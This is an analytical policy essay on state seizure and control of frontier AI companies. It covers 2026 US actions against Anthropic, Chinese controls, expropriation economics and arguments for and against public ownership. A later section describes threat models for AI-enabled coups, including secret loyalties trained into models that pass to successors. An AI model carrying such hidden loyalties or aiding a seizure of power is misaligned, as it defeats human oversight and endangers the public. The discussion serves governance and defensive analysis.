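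The shares gave the government little direct control. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel ever gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. This makes it costly for Intel to sell the factories, which the government wants to keep under American ownership. Intel still decides what it makes and for whom.

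Two months earlier, the government had gained much more control over U.S. Steel while owning almost none of it. When it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, it took a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in an AI company could let the president veto the release of a model or a change in its terms of use.

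The debate has since moved to AI companies themselves. President Trump has spoken about public shares in them, OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would give citizens a stake in the gains from AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has his own plan for public ownership. Supporters of public shareholding mostly want to spread the profits of AI rather than control the companies. A fund could do that with non-voting shares, which would give the public about as much influence over a model as a pension fund's customers have over the companies it invests in.

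Non-voting shares could still change how the government behaves. A government that earns money from AI companies has a reason to protect their profits, perhaps by being lenient about safety rules or by favouring the companies it partly owns. It would also have a reason not to seize them, since a takeover that drove away staff and customers would destroy the value of its shares. This deterrent would be weaker in an emergency, when a government cares less about dividends.

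### How China steers its AI companies

The Chinese government can influence almost every important decision of a private AI company without buying it. Since August 2023, any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under guidance from 2024, companies were to prepare at least 500 test questions that their models should refuse, and the models were to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Many of the forbidden topics are political. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted an American company to remove refusals from its contract and its models.

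Chinese officials also use very small shareholdings to exert control. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's leading AI developers. The purchaser gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The American government owns about 10 per cent of Intel but has no director on its board.

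The Chinese government also influences AI companies through their choice of chips. In September 2025, according to press reports, the internet regulator told China's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips, and it has helped to pay for data centres that use them. This pressure can slow AI development. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly had to delay a model in 2025 after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips and the training kept failing.

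Chinese officials can even restrict AI companies' staff, the part of a company that an American government would find hardest to control. According to press reports in 2025, some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. Chinese researchers can still resign, but they have more difficulty taking their knowledge to a foreign competitor. A 2017 law also obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and it sets out no procedure for a company to resist a request it thinks improper.

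Companies also know what can happen to those who displease the government. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group, a payments company, from selling shares to the public, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale, worth more than $34 billion, would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before. Anthropic also suffered after its leaders criticised officials, but it sued within days and won in one of its two cases, while Ant restructured its business to suit the regulators.

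A state with this much influence has little to gain from nationalisation. If Beijing took over DeepSeek or Alibaba's AI business, it would have to fund the work and manage the researchers, and would probably weaken the competition between companies that has helped China to keep up. Leaving the companies private also lets officials blame them when a model fails. China has let its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which suggests that it has so far cared more about growth and about models' public output than about exclusive control. That could change if it came to see a particular model as a decisive military advantage, and its existing tools would let it take control quickly.

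Outsiders see only part of how this works. Chinese companies seldom challenge the government in court, so there is no equivalent of Lin's 59-page ruling, with its emails and meeting minutes. Some companies may resist more successfully in private than outsiders know.

### What form of control each episode was

| Episode | Form of control | Decision affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026 | Threat of compulsion | Use | Anthropic refused |
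| Blacklisting of Anthropic, from February 2026 | Punishment for refusing a sale | None directly | Wider bans struck down, Pentagon exclusion upheld |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Compulsion | Release and use | Lifted after 18 days |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary cooperation | None | Companies can decline |
| Intel shares, August 2025 | Share purchase under pressure | Little beyond the sale of factories | Government became a large shareholder |
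| Chinese registration rules, since 2023 | Compulsion through licensing | Release and the model's answers | Permanent |

The blacklisting is the hardest of these to classify. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is fairly close to a customer's decision to stop buying, which is not seizure. Hegseth's order to contractors was different, because it threatened Anthropic's unrelated business to make the company change its terms of use. If the order had stood, it would have worked as compulsion without a direct command from the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and control of all its decisions. But other AI companies saw the consequences of refusing, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" applies to their contracts too.

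The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closest to seizure. For 18 days the government, rather than Anthropic, decided who could use the two models. The order also resembled classification, since it stopped Anthropic from sharing the models even with some of its own staff. However, it didn't make Anthropic's methods secret, and the company's American researchers could keep working with both models.

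No government appropriated a frontier AI company in these episodes. The US government did not confiscate weights or data centres, replace managers or take over research. It already had copies of Claude running on its own systems, which Anthropic could not see into or switch off, but it had obtained them by contract and needed Anthropic for newer versions. No government gained exclusive control of a frontier model either. Claude stayed on sale to the public while federal agencies were ending their use of it, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while its customers could not use them.

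## When seizure pays for a state

In 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic, blacklisted it and blocked two of its models, but did not take it over. Economists have long studied why governments take over some companies and not others, mostly in the case of foreign oil and mining companies in developing countries. They use the term expropriation risk for the chance, as owners and investors see it, that a government will take an asset or most of its value.

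State takeovers of foreign companies were fairly rare even at their peak. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite a count of at least 1,535 companies that foreign owners had to give up in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. These made up 4.4 per cent of all foreign-owned companies there by book value. But this doesn't show that the risk was small, because companies that feared a takeover may have stayed away or invested cautiously.

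### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon proposed the "obsolescing bargain" as an explanation of why governments go back on their agreements with foreign companies. Before a mining company builds anything, it can choose another country, so the government offers it low taxes and other favours. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and local firms and engineers gradually learn to do the company's job. The government then needs the company less, and can tax it more or take the mine.

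Chile nationalised two American copper companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) recounts that Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in the country and got nothing. Alliances like Kennecott's may let a company that can't prevent a takeover make it more expensive for the state.

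Both sides would gain if the government could promise never to seize the mine, because the company would then invest more. But no outside court can make the government keep such a promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Thomas and Worrall worked out which agreements can last anyway. If the two sides dealt with each other for only one year, the government would take everything the mine produced, and the company would foresee this and invest nothing. If they expect to go on dealing with each other, the government keeps the agreement as long as (in simplified form):

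*its payment this year + δ × the value of its future payments ≥ this year's whole output*

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the government cares about the future. Suppose the output is worth 100 and the government's share is 40. The government gives up 60 by keeping its word, so it will do so only if the future payments are worth at least 60 to it today.

A bigger mine gives the government more to seize, so the company at first invests less than is efficient. Thomas and Worrall find that the best agreement also postpones payments to the government. As these payments come closer, the government has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more.

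### Evidence from oil

Oil offers the best test of these ideas, because takeovers of oil companies are easy to count and the oil price is public. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments are more likely to nationalise when oil prices are high and political institutions are weak. An earlier version of the study covered 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002, according to their summary for VoxEU. They compared the oil price with its long-term trend, and measured institutions by the limits on a country's executive and by its level of democracy. The results held when they controlled for permanent differences between countries, so the same country was more likely to seize oil companies when its institutions were weaker.

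A government may respond to high oil prices by seizing a company, although a tax that rose with the price would bring in much of the same money and leave the more efficient private company in charge. In Guriev and colleagues' model, the problem is again commitment, because the government can't bind itself not to seize the company later and the company can't bind itself to pay high taxes. When prices jump, the oil available now becomes so valuable compared with future revenue that the government takes it, even though the industry will then produce less.

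Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005 and counted the founding of national oil companies instead of individual takeovers. Nationalisation was again more likely when prices were high and limits on leaders were weak. It also came in waves, which Mahdavi attributes to a lower risk of retaliation once other countries have nationalised. If that is right, the first government to take over a frontier AI company would make it easier for others to do the same.

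Iran doesn't fit the pattern well. It nationalised its oil in 1951, when prices were low and its leaders' power was fairly limited for a country that was not a democracy. Mahdavi points out that Britain had been taking a larger share of the profits than Iran. Saudi Arabia and the United States had split profits almost equally, and Saudi Arabia waited until 1974 to nationalise. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that a government may seize an industry out of resentment as well as for money.

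These studies mostly concern foreign companies, often in countries with weak courts, so they can't predict how the United States would treat an American company. The finding about prices probably carries over best, because a sudden advance in AI, like a jump in the oil price, could tempt a government by making something it could take much more valuable. The finding about institutions suggests that the risk is lower in the United States than in most of the countries studied, but would rise if Congress and the courts became less able to restrain the president.

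### A rule for when to seize

A simple rule follows from this work. A state gains by seizing a company if the value of control, minus compensation, lost output and political cost, exceeds what it could get by buying or regulating:

*V − C − L − P > A*

- V, the value of control, is what the state gains from making the decisions itself. This includes any advantage from having a capability that its rivals lack.
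- C is the compensation it pays the owners.
- L, lost output, is the value that disappears because staff and customers leave or the state runs the company badly.
- P, political cost, covers lost votes, lawsuits, foreign retaliation and investors who stay away afterwards.
- A, the alternative, is the net value of the best arrangement the state could reach by buying from the company or regulating it.

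Lost output can be very large. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, compared oil production per worker in the five years before and after takeovers in Algeria, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. It fell by 30 to 60 per cent relative to the United States, partly because governments hired many more workers. But Saudi Arabia took over its oil company gradually in the 1970s and left the American partners to run the fields, and foreigners made up almost half the workforce. Its production rose by 167 per cent during the decade, while production in Venezuela, which lost nearly all its foreign staff, fell by over 40 per cent. The two countries differed in other ways, including their oil fields, so staffing can't explain the whole gap.

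The political damage from a seizure depends heavily on what the government still has to lose. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised three American companies' petrol distribution, and the United States suspended aid the next year. With the aid already lost, Sri Lanka went on to nationalise nearly all the rest of the industry. The economist Lucke found that foreign investment dropped sharply after expropriations in Bolivia and Venezuela. It hardly changed after Argentina took over an oil company in 2012, because the country's 2001 debt default had already damaged its reputation. The United States has far more to lose, since its AI companies depend on private investors for enormous sums.

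Suppose a government is considering a takeover of the leading AI company. The numbers here are invented. Control is worth 50 points to the government for unrestricted use of a frontier model, plus 10 for each month of the company's lead over the next company, because nobody else has anything as good during that time. Compensation costs 30 points, and political damage takes away another 20. If a share of the key staff leave, the value of control falls by that share. The government could instead buy the model on the company's terms, which rule out some uses. The model would then be worth 40 points and cost 10, for a net gain of 30.

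With a five-month lead, V is 100. If 30 per cent of the key staff leave, L is 30, and the takeover yields 100 − 30 − 30 − 20 = 20 points. Buying yields 30 points, so the government does better to buy.

| Case | Lead in months | Key staff who leave | V | L | Takeover brings | Alternative brings | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 30% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 30 | No |
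| Longer lead | 10 | 30% | 150 | 45 | 55 | 30 | Yes |
| Close competitor | 1 | 30% | 60 | 18 | −8 | 30 | No |
| Few staff leave | 5 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Longer lead, but most staff leave | 10 | 60% | 150 | 90 | 10 | 30 | No |
| Comparable open model exists | 0 | 30% | 50 | 15 | −15 | 45 | No |

In the last case, the government can download the open model, remove its restrictions and run it for 5 points, so it has even less reason to take over the company.

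If staff losses match the starting case, a takeover benefits the state once the lead exceeds about six and a half months. If the lead is five months, as in the starting case, it does so only if fewer than a fifth of the key staff leave. The damage might not be proportional to the number who leave, however. jhallard expects the first three or four departures to do much of it, which would make even a small walkout seriously damaging for the government.

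### Why ownership is worth less in AI

A government that seizes an oil field shuts the company out, because a field can have only one operator. But if it copies a model's weights, the company and its customers can still use the model alongside the government. To gain exclusive control, the government would also have to stop them from using it, which would destroy much of the company's income. Even then, the government would gain little if another company had a model nearly as good.

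A model also loses its value much faster than an oil field. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that frontier models lose their value within months, perform similarly and face free competitors only a few months behind. Their opinion piece includes no measurements, but if it is roughly right, a slow takeover makes little sense. If lawsuits delayed a takeover for six months, about as long as Anthropic's case in San Francisco took, the five-month lead in the example would be gone before the government got control. The government would then depend on the company's staff to build a new lead.

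Schneier and Sanders still favour nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in the companies. They want a public service rather than an advantage over rival countries, so a short lead matters less to them. A fall in share prices would also reduce the compensation the government owed. Nationalising the companies then would resemble the rescue of the American railways in 1917, whereas governments tended to take over oil companies when the industry was most profitable.

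Companies whose technology keeps changing tend to keep their bargaining power with governments. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Governments could gain the stronger bargaining position where the technology was mature. Where it kept changing and production was spread across countries, governments' power grew very slowly, and the companies sometimes became stronger. Frontier AI looks much more like these changing industries than like a copper mine, because a government that wants future models has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that develops them.

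Data centres are an exception. The obsolescing bargain applies to them fairly well because they are expensive, fixed in place and useful to another operator. A government may offer cheap land and quick permits before construction and demand priority access afterwards. The chips lose value as newer ones appear, but the power supply and buildings last for decades.

Compulsion avoids many of the drawbacks of ownership, because the company stays in business and the government needn't manage it. In the example, an order could give the government unrestricted use, worth 50 points. If the government pays the usual price of 10 and loses another 5 because a tenth of the key staff leave, it is left with 35. The order then beats an ordinary purchase as long as it does less than 5 points of political damage.

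If the company refuses to sell and the nearest substitute brings only 15 points, an order is worthwhile even if it does up to 20 points of political damage. This may help explain why the Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon had a substitute through its agreement with OpenAI, so it had less to gain from forcing Anthropic to supply it.

Classification can also protect a lead for less than a takeover would cost. If a company discovers a better training method, the government can order it kept secret to stop foreign developers from reading about it, without buying the company or replacing its managers. The order works only if the method doesn't leak and others don't soon find it themselves. It also slows domestic companies that could have built on the method, as secrecy orders on patents did in the Second World War.

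Two developments could make ownership attractive again. The first is automated research, because a company that needs fewer people loses less when staff quit. In the example, reducing the share who leave from 30 to 10 per cent is enough to make the takeover worthwhile. jhallard thinks a patient government might wait for this. But staff are less likely to quit if they think they can still influence the company from inside, so automation may make less difference than the example suggests.

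The other is a belief that one particular AI model will decide the balance of world power. In Thomas and Worrall's economic model, a government restrains itself only because there is always another year ahead. If it knew that a certain year was the last, it would seize everything. Officials who believed, rightly or wrongly, that the next AI model would be decisive would be in nearly the same position, since they would care little about what the company might build for them later.

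### Concentration raises the prize

If one company is far ahead, a government that takes it over gets AI nobody else has. It also has only one set of managers, staff and data centres to deal with. In the example, cutting the lead from five months to one turns a takeover from a gain of 20 points into a loss of 8. More competition therefore makes each company a less attractive target.

But competition protects companies less well against compulsion. When several companies offer similar models, a government can punish one that refuses and buy from another. Punishing a company with no equal is harder, because the government would be hurting its only supplier. A sole leader therefore has more power to refuse an order, though it is also the company most worth taking over.

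Diffusion can also alarm a government. Officials may be content to supervise one careful company whose model finds flaws in banking software, but they may worry much more about criminals and hostile states if twenty companies sell such models. Taking over one of the twenty would hardly help, so officials would be more likely to license the whole industry, restrict chips or make research secret. Diffusion may therefore replace a small chance of a takeover with a larger chance of controls on every developer.

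The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be an early example. Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. The Cairo Review cites press reports that Amazon's cloud business had warned officials of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The details remain disputed, but wider access to the model seems to have made the government more anxious about it. The Cairo Review also lists a Chinese breakthrough and a major gap in the controls on foreign data centres among the events that could push the United States towards a takeover. Both would weaken the American lead. That would reduce the exclusive value of American companies, but it would also make officials more afraid of what others might do.

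Intervention can itself increase diffusion. The Cairo Review argues that foreign customers who fear sudden American restrictions have a stronger reason to choose Chinese open models, which may perform less well but which Washington can't switch off. A government that counts only what it gains from an order will overlook these lost customers, who may not return when it lifts the order.

### How companies respond to the risk

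Companies that expect a government to seize their property protect themselves before it acts. Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied 3,494 oil and gas sites owned by seven large Western companies. Among those that started production between 1975 and 1999, sites in countries with weak institutions took about two years longer to produce two-thirds of their 35-year output. Toews and Troya-Martinez estimate that this delay cost the average country about $120 million a year.

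Fear of expropriation seems to have caused the delays. In the early 1960s, when companies could still rely on British, French and American military power to deter takeovers, sites in countries with weak and strong institutions developed at the same pace. After 1968, when takeovers became more common, investment and production slowed in the countries with weak institutions. This is fairly good evidence because it compares sites within the same seven companies, though other political changes in those countries could explain part of the difference.

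Companies that fear seizure may also hurry to extract what they can, as in Venezuela. In 1958 the government raised its share of oil profits from 50 to 65 per cent and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Investment fell by more than 70 per cent within three years, while it stayed stable in the rest of the world. The companies looked for less new oil but pumped more of what they had already found. By the takeover in 1975, foreigners had fallen from 12 to about 2 per cent of the workforce. Çakır Melek suggests that the rapid pumping may have looked to the government like looting and encouraged it to nationalise, so the companies' fear of seizure may have helped to cause it.

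In a simulation of the Venezuelan industry, Çakır Melek found that a sudden takeover would have done less long-term damage than one the companies could see coming. A government that has decided on seizure therefore has a reason to conceal its plans. This also makes any government's promise not to seize less believable, because one planning a takeover would promise the same.

AI companies do not yet seem to be investing less. Anthropic's October prospectus set out huge compute commitments and a plan to sell shares to the public, months after the government had blacklisted the company and blocked its models. In jhallard's thought experiment, political threats scare off investors and leave a company unable to pay for its compute. The government then rescues it in return for board seats, gaining control without paying full price for the company. So far, real investors appear either to think a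 takeover unlikely or to expect good compensation. They may also believe that a company that waits will fall behind regardless of what the government does.

An AI company that feared seizure would behave a little differently from an oil company in the same position, because selling a model doesn't use it up. But a company that expected to lose control within a year would have less reason to pay for safety research that might take three years to produce results. It might also release a model early, while it could still choose the terms. No public evidence shows that an AI company has done either out of fear of seizure, and competition gives companies reasons to hurry anyway.

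A company can also protect itself by hiding or withholding what a state would want to seize. Thomas and Worrall mention companies that place parts of an operation in different countries, use technology that outsiders can't easily run, or hold back crucial investments. After cancelling a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, Imperial Oil resumed it in six separate stages so it could check at each stage whether the terms were still good. An AI company could similarly keep important methods out of its written records, divide research among several countries, or tell government testers as little as possible.

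This would make the company harder to seize, but also harder to run, since its own staff need those records. Hiding its work to avoid seizure could also make seizure more likely. The Cairo Review predicts that pressure for a takeover will grow if the government learns of an important training run too late or can't evaluate a new model independently.

Companies may also invite seizure by describing their products as weapons. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic accepted the main premise of state control when it withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. It adds that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can be self-fulfilling, since they encourage Washington and Beijing to treat AI companies as parts of a weapons programme. Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in the question as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has rejected the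 comparison on the grounds that Nvidia's chips are also used for video games and medical imaging.

The argument is right about the comparison with nuclear weapons but goes too far if it discourages warnings. The National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos, so officials would have learned what the model could do even if Anthropic had not announced it, but the public might not have. If a company publishes what its model did in a hacking test and which safeguards it added, officials have grounds for a specific restriction, whereas comparing the model to the atomic bomb suggests that the government should take over the whole company.

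## Whether state control would be worse than private control

An AI company that tries to avoid a state takeover presumably expects it to be bad for the company, but it might still be good for everyone else. In 2026 people on both the left and the right thought so. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies. In June President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). If state control would be an improvement, measures that prevent seizure would do harm even if they had no other drawbacks.

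### The case for state control

Frontier AI companies expose people to risks they never agreed to. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) attacks a bill Anthropic drafted, saying it would let regulators block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and wants the government to confiscate the companies without paying for them.

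The argument about consent is good even if Hubinger's estimate is far too high, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. But it supports binding rules at least as well as public ownership, since governments decide how safe an airliner must be without owning Boeing. Ackerman's method also fits the aim badly. It relies on the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows requisitioning and whose remaining powers belong to the president. It would also hand AI companies over to the security state, although Ackerman complains that they are embedding themselves in it.

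In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the best-known forecast of state control, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working at a secure site. Security was central to his forecast because he thought no start-up could protect such powerful technology from foreign spies. By December 2026 no government had announced such a project, though the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models.

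The companies did have a security problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in 2024 that none of them met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To defend against a foreign state, a company may need help from its own government's intelligence agencies. But the agencies can help without the state owning the company, and state ownership did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project.

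A single government project would also end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing customers to a domestic rival. This advantage could disappear if the government founded the project to race against China. A commission that advises Congress on China proposed such a project in 2024, calling it a "Manhattan Project-like program".

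Supporters of public ownership on the left care more about who benefits. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the companies built AI from humanity's collective work, so the public should own it, and that any bailout should mean nationalisation. Schneier and Sanders have a more detailed plan to turn the research side of OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centres like water or electricity companies. The laboratories would train only on properly licensed data, take no money from advertisers, and avoid the waste of several companies training similar models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though none has replaced a frontier company.

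Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil service terms and let the dissatisfied leave. The laboratories could then lose many of the people who make the companies worth taking over. The proposal also applies only if investors reject the companies, which had not happened by December 2026. The openness they want conflicts with the case for security, because a laboratory whose work is transparent to the public can't be the guarded site that Aschenbrenner had in mind. A government would have to give up much of one benefit to get the other.

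State control might matter most if a company were about to become more powerful than its government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers a future in which AI improves so fast that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could soon overpower everybody else. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. If that developer were a company, its AI would by default obey the chief executive or the board. A chief executive with such AI could ignore the board, and company law was not designed to restrain anyone that powerful. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with a few large shareholders.

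Forethought concludes that this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable. It adds that the government would probably step in anyway, and that a hasty intervention would go badly. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't argue in the note that a government project is desirable overall.

### Losing the mutual check

The same note also contains one of the best arguments against a takeover. A government has far more force than a company, can watch what it does, and can take control if it becomes too powerful. Nobody inside the country could do the same to a government project. Other countries could try to restrain the project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, but both are dangerous.

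The power to seize a company may be most useful while the government has not yet used it, because the state can still step in if a private company behaves recklessly but no longer has that remedy if its own project does. This reasoning fails if officials would notice the danger only once the company could resist them, so it depends on inspections and early access to new models. It also implies that a company nobody could seize would be dangerous, because the state could not step in.

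*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI companies private and open to investors worldwide. One benefit Bostrom expects is "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the government would both have significant power. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already roughly resembles this model. Anthropic showed how a company's veto can work in February 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Because it was a separate organisation with money and lawyers, it could take the government to court, whereas Pentagon employees who objected to the same uses could write a memo or resign.

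This was only a partial check on the government, because the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. Chinese AI companies are also privately owned, but they can refuse their government very little. Private ownership seems to restrain a state only where courts will enforce a company's rights.

Some people would object that an unelected executive has no right to veto an elected government's decisions. The objection would be much more convincing if only one company could supply what the army needed.

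Secrecy weakens the democratic case for a state project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and even they learned very little. Vice-President Harry Truman found out about it after President Roosevelt's death. Wartime elections gave Americans no say over a programme that hardly any of their representatives had heard of. AI companies keep secrets too, but a government that has classified the work can imprison a former employee for talking to a newspaper, which a company usually can't do.

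Public ownership could also make AI worse. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. It predicts that this would lead to favouritism and protection of established firms, which are the institute's usual concerns about government. It also argues that broad taxes and general regulation could address the same worries as public ownership. The American telephone takeover fits the prediction, since Burleson used his year in charge to merge competing networks. But private AI is already concentrated, so the loss of competition would be smaller than in an industry with hundreds of firms.

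### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep their offices running, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helped build. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that was far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anything its opponents had.

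Company executives, as well as heads of state, could try to use AI to seize power. An executive is better placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model, because a small technical team controls the training. A head of state commands an army and a police force, and many people will obey an order because it comes from the lawful government. While the company and the state are separate, a plotter in either one has to persuade, deceive or defeat the other. If the state takes over the company, the same people hold both the technical and the military advantages.

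Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on what future AI could do rather than on past cases. The argument would be weak if AI systems remained too unreliable to replace soldiers and officials. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which would be very useful in a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful AI. A government project could do all of this, but it probably wouldn't if the government took over the company because its models refused too much.

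### Counting the people excluded

Bostrom points out that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares this with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

The calculation lines people up from the smallest share to the largest and plots the running total. If B is the area under this curve, then:

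*G = 1 − 2B*

Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal shares in the national project and nobody else has any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The region under it is a triangle with area B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so G = 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

For worldwide share ownership, Bostrom starts with the coefficient for global wealth, 0.889. Shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares but only about 35 per cent of all wealth. Bostrom therefore guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, which makes it slightly more equal than the national project.

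For any project whose members have equal shares, the formula reduces to 1 minus the fraction of the world's population they make up.

| Who has a share | Share of world population | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, equally | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| Americans and citizens of the European Union, equally | about 10% | 0.90 |
| Chinese citizens, equally | about 17% | 0.83 |
| Shareholders worldwide, unequally | – | 0.90–0.92 |

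By this measure, a joint American and European project would do about as well as worldwide share ownership, and a Chinese national project would do much better than either. But the calculation assumes that everyone in the country has an equal say, and Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who would run the project. Bostrom acknowledges that this assumption is optimistic even for the United States.

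The figure for shareholders has a similar problem, because owning shares often brings little influence. In Bostrom's own illustration, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of a company in 1,000-vote shares and the public held the rest in one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Control is also far more concentrated than ownership at Anthropic and Meta. Even in ordinary large American companies, three fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but most savers choose a fund for its costs and returns, not for how it votes.

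For foreigners, the difference between state and private control is more about money than influence. Foreign shareholders would lose future profits in a takeover, and their governments would lose tax on those profits. Foreigners have little influence to lose. In June 2026 the US government barred them from two of Anthropic's models without owning any of the company.

Forethought worries more about who controls a project from inside. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while then including the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. This is a good reason to fear autocracy more than exclusion. But the project would still exclude seven or eight billion people, and their governments might take drastic action to stop it.

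### Who orders a takeover and when it ends

Sanders's plan would go through Congress and impose a one-time levy of 50 per cent on the shares of the major AI companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven companies at about $2.5 trillion and calls the plan confiscation, which would require compensation under the Constitution. The plan may well be bad law, but its opponents can read it, propose amendments, vote against it and challenge it in court.

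The Trump administration's talks with AI companies offer much less protection. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, Masnick (2026) cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Sanders wants ten times that, but a small stake that a president negotiates in private could be more worrying. A company that fears another export order might agree to conditions on its models that Congress never sees.

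Legislation alone doesn't make a takeover safe. In 1918 President Wilson broke his promise to take over the telegraphs and telephones only if there was a strike. A law would be much safer if, instead of relying on a promise, it included such a condition in its text, limited what the government could do with the company, and let courts enforce both.

An end date helps for the same reason. Forethought wants any government-led project to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. People could then design a permanent arrangement when they understood the technology better. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, began with a temporary structure like this.

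But an end date protects a telephone network better than an AI company. AT&T got back much the same wires it had handed over a year earlier. An AI company might get back an old model while the government kept a copy and the more powerful successors it had since built. To restore the earlier balance, the law would also have to cover copies, successors and research results.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce the date when state control ends. Forethought notes that handing power back would be voluntary if the project had become more powerful than every other institution. Temporary control is therefore much easier to defend for a month-long emergency, such as a model helping criminals attack hospitals, than for the period in which a government hopes to build AI that nobody else can match.

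### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how the government could centralise AI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. The technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe at four points: before training a large model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

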